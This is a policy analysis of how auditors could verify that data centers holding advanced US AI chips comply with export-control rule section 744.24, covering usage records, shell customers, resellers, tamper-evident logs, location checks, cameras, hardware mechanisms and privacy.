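Use is harder to audit than location because a lease that has ended leaves traces only in contracts, bank accounts, logs and share registers, many of which the operator controls. Avellar rates the effectiveness of ten ways of verifying compliance with chip controls. Three of the six methods for location receive a "high" rating, but none of the four for users or uses does. The ratings are judgements, not test results, but they are consistent with use being harder to audit.

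An audit of usage records could cover the whole period between visits, provided the records are complete and accurate. An auditor in October can read a log from March, whereas a chip count shows only where the chips are on the day of the count.

### What section 744.24 requires

Until recently, auditors had no reason to look for such rentals. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which avoids this limit by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered,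 in a D:5 country or Macau.

An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even though no hardware moves. Morrison Foerster notes that a change of use counts even if the chips' holder had no part in the original sale. Operators that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

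Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number of chips at the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 759.5

and the 760th chip crosses it. That is 95 eight-chip servers, or 3.8 percent of a site with 20,000 chips.

The threshold is low compared with what training the largest models requires. At 40 percent of peak speed, chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP would take more than five years to complete a 10^26-operation training run. A barred customer just below the threshold could still run or adapt existing models.

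Splitting a lease between buildings doesn't avoid the rule if the buildings are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. If a Chinese customer has 500 of the Johor firm's chips at one site and 500 at a linked site in Indonesia, the total is 15,000,000 TPP, but an auditor in Johor would see only the 500 chips there.

It is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to customers combined, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If it applies to each customer, ten Chinese tenants could rent 700 chips each. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves D:5 customers from the rest, which implies that the tenants' chips count together. An auditor should probably use this stricter reading.

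The other difficulty is that TPP measures speed, while bills usually show total chip-hours. A monthly bill for 300,000 chip-hours could mean 417 chips running all month, which is under the limit, or 3,000 chips running for 100 hours, which is far over it, so the auditor needs to know how many chips the customer had at once.

The rule depends on what the exporter or operator knew. BIS guidance says that companies can't "self-blind" by avoiding information about their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that a customer's signed assurance may no longer be enough when other facts suggest a high probability of diversion. So an auditor should look for both barred customers and warning signs that the operator ignored.

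### An audit six months after the lease

Suppose that from 1 January to 31 March 2027 the Johor firm leases 2,000 chips, without a licence, to a company in Kuala Lumpur whose parent is in Shanghai. An auditor arrives on 1 October and asks about the year so far. Every chip is in its rack, and other customers have been using the 2,000 chips since April.

The auditor should start with a chip and a date rather than the firm's customer list, which may leave out the tenant. The auditor draws a serial number and a day at random, then asks whose work the chip was running that day and under which contract. The lease takes up 180,000 of the period's 2.73 million chip-days, or 6.6 percent. By the same formula used for opening servers, 44 draws give a 95 percent chance of selecting a leased chip-day at least once.

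Sampling is therefore the easy part, and the audit depends on the records behind each answer. The most direct record is the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, which can show which account used which chips and when. But the firm's administrators run the scheduler and could delete or rename the account.

Even an honest firm may have no logs left from February, because many systems overwrite old logs after a few weeks or months. The January 2025 standard required operators to keep usage records but did not specify what they should contain. Avellar wrote in September 2026 that the EAR's general record-keeping rules did not even cover inventory logs. The November rule amends those rules, so they may now cover more records.

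Access logs show when someone signed in and from which network address. An address in Shanghai is good evidence that somebody there used the account, but an address in Singapore proves little, since anyone can rent a relay there for a few dollars a month. If the tenant rents whole servers and installs its own software, the firm's logs may show only that it handed over 250 machines.

A contract gives the tenant's legal name, the number of chips, the price and perhaps a stated purpose. The auditor can ask the tenant for its copy and compare it with the other party's. This exposes a firm that has altered its copy, but not parties who agreed on a false purpose or put the real terms in a side letter.

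Payments are harder to alter because banks keep their own records. The lease would bring in about $8.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Financial auditors often write directly to a client's bank to confirm balances, and a chip auditor could do the same for large receipts if the licence required the firm to consent. A careful tenant could avoid this check by paying a sister company of the Johor firm in another country. The firm's books would then show 2,000 chips that earned nothing for three months, which the auditor should question.

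Even if the firm has deleted every trace of the lease, it still has to explain what the 2,000 chips were doing for 90 days, because the hours for all customers, repairs and idle time must add up to the hours in the period. It could say that the chips were idle, but the grid company has the site's meter readings. If a busy chip draws 600 watts more than an idle one, 2,000 busy chips add 1.2 megawatts to a site that uses about 15. An analyst would probably notice the difference on a site with steady demand.

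The firm would do better to say that the chips were busy with its own research or with a customer willing to lie. Electricity records can't disprove that, because a chip draws the same power whoever rents it. The auditor's best response is to contact the supposed customer and ask how many chips it used in February and what it paid. The firm could still cheat, but it would need a second company to lie for it, with matching bank records.

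### Shell customers and resold capacity

To show that the lease was illegal, the auditor has to find it in the records and also discover that the tenant in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a group in Shanghai. Company registers list the legal shareholders, who may be nominees holding the shares for somebody else under a private agreement, and some countries' registers are not public. US investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 and have yet to settle publicly whether Chinese interests own it. An auditor with a few days and a database subscription is much less likely to identify a company's real owners.

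Ownership can also change. If the Shanghai group sold its stake in May, a search in October would find a Malaysian owner, so the auditor needs a dated extract from the register for the months of the lease. A firm that checks customers only when they sign up could also miss a Chinese group's later purchase of an existing tenant.

A shell company may be detectable because it is too small for the amount of computing it rents. Renting 2,000 chips for a year would cost about $35 million at the same price, which is a lot for a company with three employees and no product. Comparing the company's stated purpose with its line of business adds little, because a plausible website and a vague description of "AI services" would probably pass. Avellar rates that method's effectiveness as low.

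Barred customers can also split a lease among several shell companies. If the auditor examines only tenants with 100 chips or more, a customer could avoid examination by renting 99 chips through each of nine companies. Comparing tenants would make the nine easier to spot, because they might sign up in the same week, pay from the same bank or connect to the same storage.

A reseller is a harder case because it may be honest. Suppose a Singapore cloud company rents the 2,000 chips and sells the capacity to 60 customers, including three Chinese customers that together use 900 chips. Section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect access", so the lease is over the limit. The Johor firm's logs show only a single Singaporean tenant with a clean record. The reseller has its customers' names, but it has no duty to admit an auditor unless its contract requires it. The Johor firm could insist on such a clause,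 and on a similar one in the contracts of anyone who buys from the reseller, but each additional contract in the chain makes compliance less likely.

A barred company could also use the chips without signing in. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" such a company, so it would apply to a Malaysian software firm that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen. But the Johor data center operator's records would show a Malaysian customer doing ordinary work, and the client's payment would go to the software firm's bank.

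BIS addressed part of this problem in its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips for China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an applicant must list any remote users from China and the seven other places the policy names. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to any user the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. BIS is asking for the right information, but the applicant provides it before delivery. The user list can be out of date within a month, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, can be copied onto one small disk.

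### Measures that work between visits

An annual audit with good records can find the lease months after it ends, when the tenant has used the computing power. Several technical measures could shorten the delay. The table covers each one separately.

| Measure | Missing chips between visits | Barred customers between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident usage logs | Little help | Yes, if the log has the customer's true identity |
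| Fixed cameras | Yes, if they cover every server | No |
| Video walkthroughs | No, they are visits by video | No |
| Delay-based location checks | Yes, for running chips that go far | No |
| Power and traffic analysis | Large losses only | Can flag unusual work, but can't name the customer |
| Secure processors on chips | Yes | Could limit what a chip runs |

A tamper-evident log makes it impossible to rewrite old entries unnoticed. The usual method gives each entry a short code, called a hash, which the software computes from the entry and from the previous code:

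h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, and H is a function whose output changes completely if any character of the input changes. If the Johor firm sends its latest code to BIS every hour, the auditor can recompute the chain in October and compare it with the codes BIS received. If someone has deleted the lease from February's entries, the codes stop matching at that point.

The technique is well tested, since web browsers rely on related public logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. A firm with an ordinary log can falsify it after hearing that an auditor is coming. With a tamper-evident log, the firm has to record a false name on the day the lease starts and keep its story consistent from then on. But the log does not verify the names entered in it, and it omits servers that administrators have disconnected from the scheduler. The auditor still has to compare the log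 with the chip inventory.

Auditors can use video for remote walkthroughs or continuous monitoring. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera around the site and follows the auditor's instructions, for example to open a certain server or hold up a code. This costs less than an in-person visit but leaves the same gap between inspections. Fixed cameras record all the time, and arms inspectors have long used them. Avellar cites the IAEA's cameras at nuclear sites, which sit in containers that reveal tampering, and the remote-controlled cameras that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

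An operator today could replace a live feed with synthetic video of a full server hall. To make this harder, Avellar recommends using cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key and placing each one in view of another. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors also use, could track movement around the racks independently of the video. With these safeguards, cameras would fill much of the gap in detecting theft, but they would not help detect the lease, because nobody touches a server during it.

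Delay-based location checks time a chip's reply to a server at a known location. They have had some testing, at least as a prototype. The chip proves its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Johor could reply within two milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17.

According to Avellar, researchers have made a rudimentary version of location verification work on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for the Chip Security Act, which would require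 location verification on exported AI chips.

An operator can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The operator can make it look nearer if the verifier estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes estimates of this kind, which use past data for each landmark to find the chip's most likely region. They are more precise than estimates based only on the speed of light, but a smuggler with a direct private cable could defeat them, because a distant chip would reply as fast as a much closer one on an ordinary connection. This method doesn't work against a verifier who relies only on the speed of light, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key or taken over a landmark. The paper also proposes checking the route that messages take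 as extra evidence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the method "relatively low precision". It can tell Johor from Shenzhen but would miss servers moved to a warehouse across town. A daily location check would cut the time in which a running chip can leave the region unnoticed from months to a day, and would cover every chip instead of a sample. It would not help with the lease, because the leased chips stay in place.

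Power and traffic data come closer to measuring use. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute and exchange results in step, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together. The power draw of chips that answer questions from the public follows their users' daily activity. Traffic between servers shows which machines are working as a group, and so roughly how large a job is. An analyst might notice a training run across 2,000 chips on the first day. It is less certain how well this would work in a hall shared by dozens of tenants, particularly if one tried to disguise its work by adding pointless computation.

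Even perfect knowledge of the workload would not identify the customer. A Malaysian university and a laboratory in Shanghai would produce the same traces if they trained the same model. BIS could still use the data to decide when to question a site between audits. A sudden 2,000-chip job at a site that had reported no customer of that size would give BIS reason to call that week instead of waiting months for the next audit.

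The most ambitious idea is to build the check into the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a design in which a secure processor accompanies the AI chip and enforces rules on what it may do. If it worked, regulators could govern chips remotely, and location would matter much less. For example, a rule might require a tenant to get a signed permit before using more than a set number of chips together.

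Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. The same work notes that the H100 seems to have some protection against owners who reinstall older software to remove a check, but describes it as likely too weak. Regulators might therefore have to wait for new chips. Someone would also have to decide which tenants get permits, which again raises the question of who owns them.

The cheapest way to detect barred customers sooner may be a reporting rule. BIS could require operators to report, before service starts, any customer that takes more than, say, 100 chips, along with the names of its owners, and to record the reports in a tamper-evident log. The Johor firm has 10,000 chips, so it could never have more than 100 such customers at once. An operator could still lie, but officials could check the names while the customer was still using the chips.

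### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to this monitoring. The number of chips a company rents, and when, can reveal that it is training a new model and how large the model is. Many operators promise customers not to look at their work. Logs of individual sign-ins are personal data in many countries, and a local privacy law may forbid an operator from giving them to a foreign government. A hospital in Malaysia might also reasonably object to an American official being able to find out what it computes.

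To apply the threshold, an auditor needs to know only who the customer is and how many chips it has at once, and the operator already collects most of that for billing. Nobody has to see training files or conversations. A floor of 100 chips would also leave out nearly all small customers, including most hospitals.

Tamper-evident logs reduce the exposure further. The hourly codes sent to BIS would reveal nothing readable, and the operator would open only the entries the auditor drew. In the Johor example, 44 draws could mean showing the auditor a few dozen entries instead of the whole customer file. The auditor could report only exceptions to BIS, but a private auditor who also works for a customer's competitor would still be a risk. Operators could ask for the right to reject such an auditor.

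The duty would probably drive some customers, especially those who already distrust Washington, to operators that ask fewer questions, perhaps ones that use Chinese chips. But G42, a large operator, has volunteered to show US officials who uses its regulated chips, which suggests that it expects its customers to tolerate the disclosure. G42 had an unusually strong reason to please Washington, so a cloud company with many small European clients might decide differently. If the duty applied to every foreign buyer of advanced US chips, those buyers couldn't win customers from each other by asking less, but they would still lose customers who preferred non-US hardware.

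The privacy objection is strongest for the recommender-system exemption, because the customer's name and chip count can't show whether it applies. Someone has to look at what the tenant is running or take the tenant's word. BIS could avoid the intrusion by requiring tenants to register and agree to inspection of their programs before they claim the exemption. A Chinese online shop that didn't want to show its programs could stay below 12,000,000 TPP instead.
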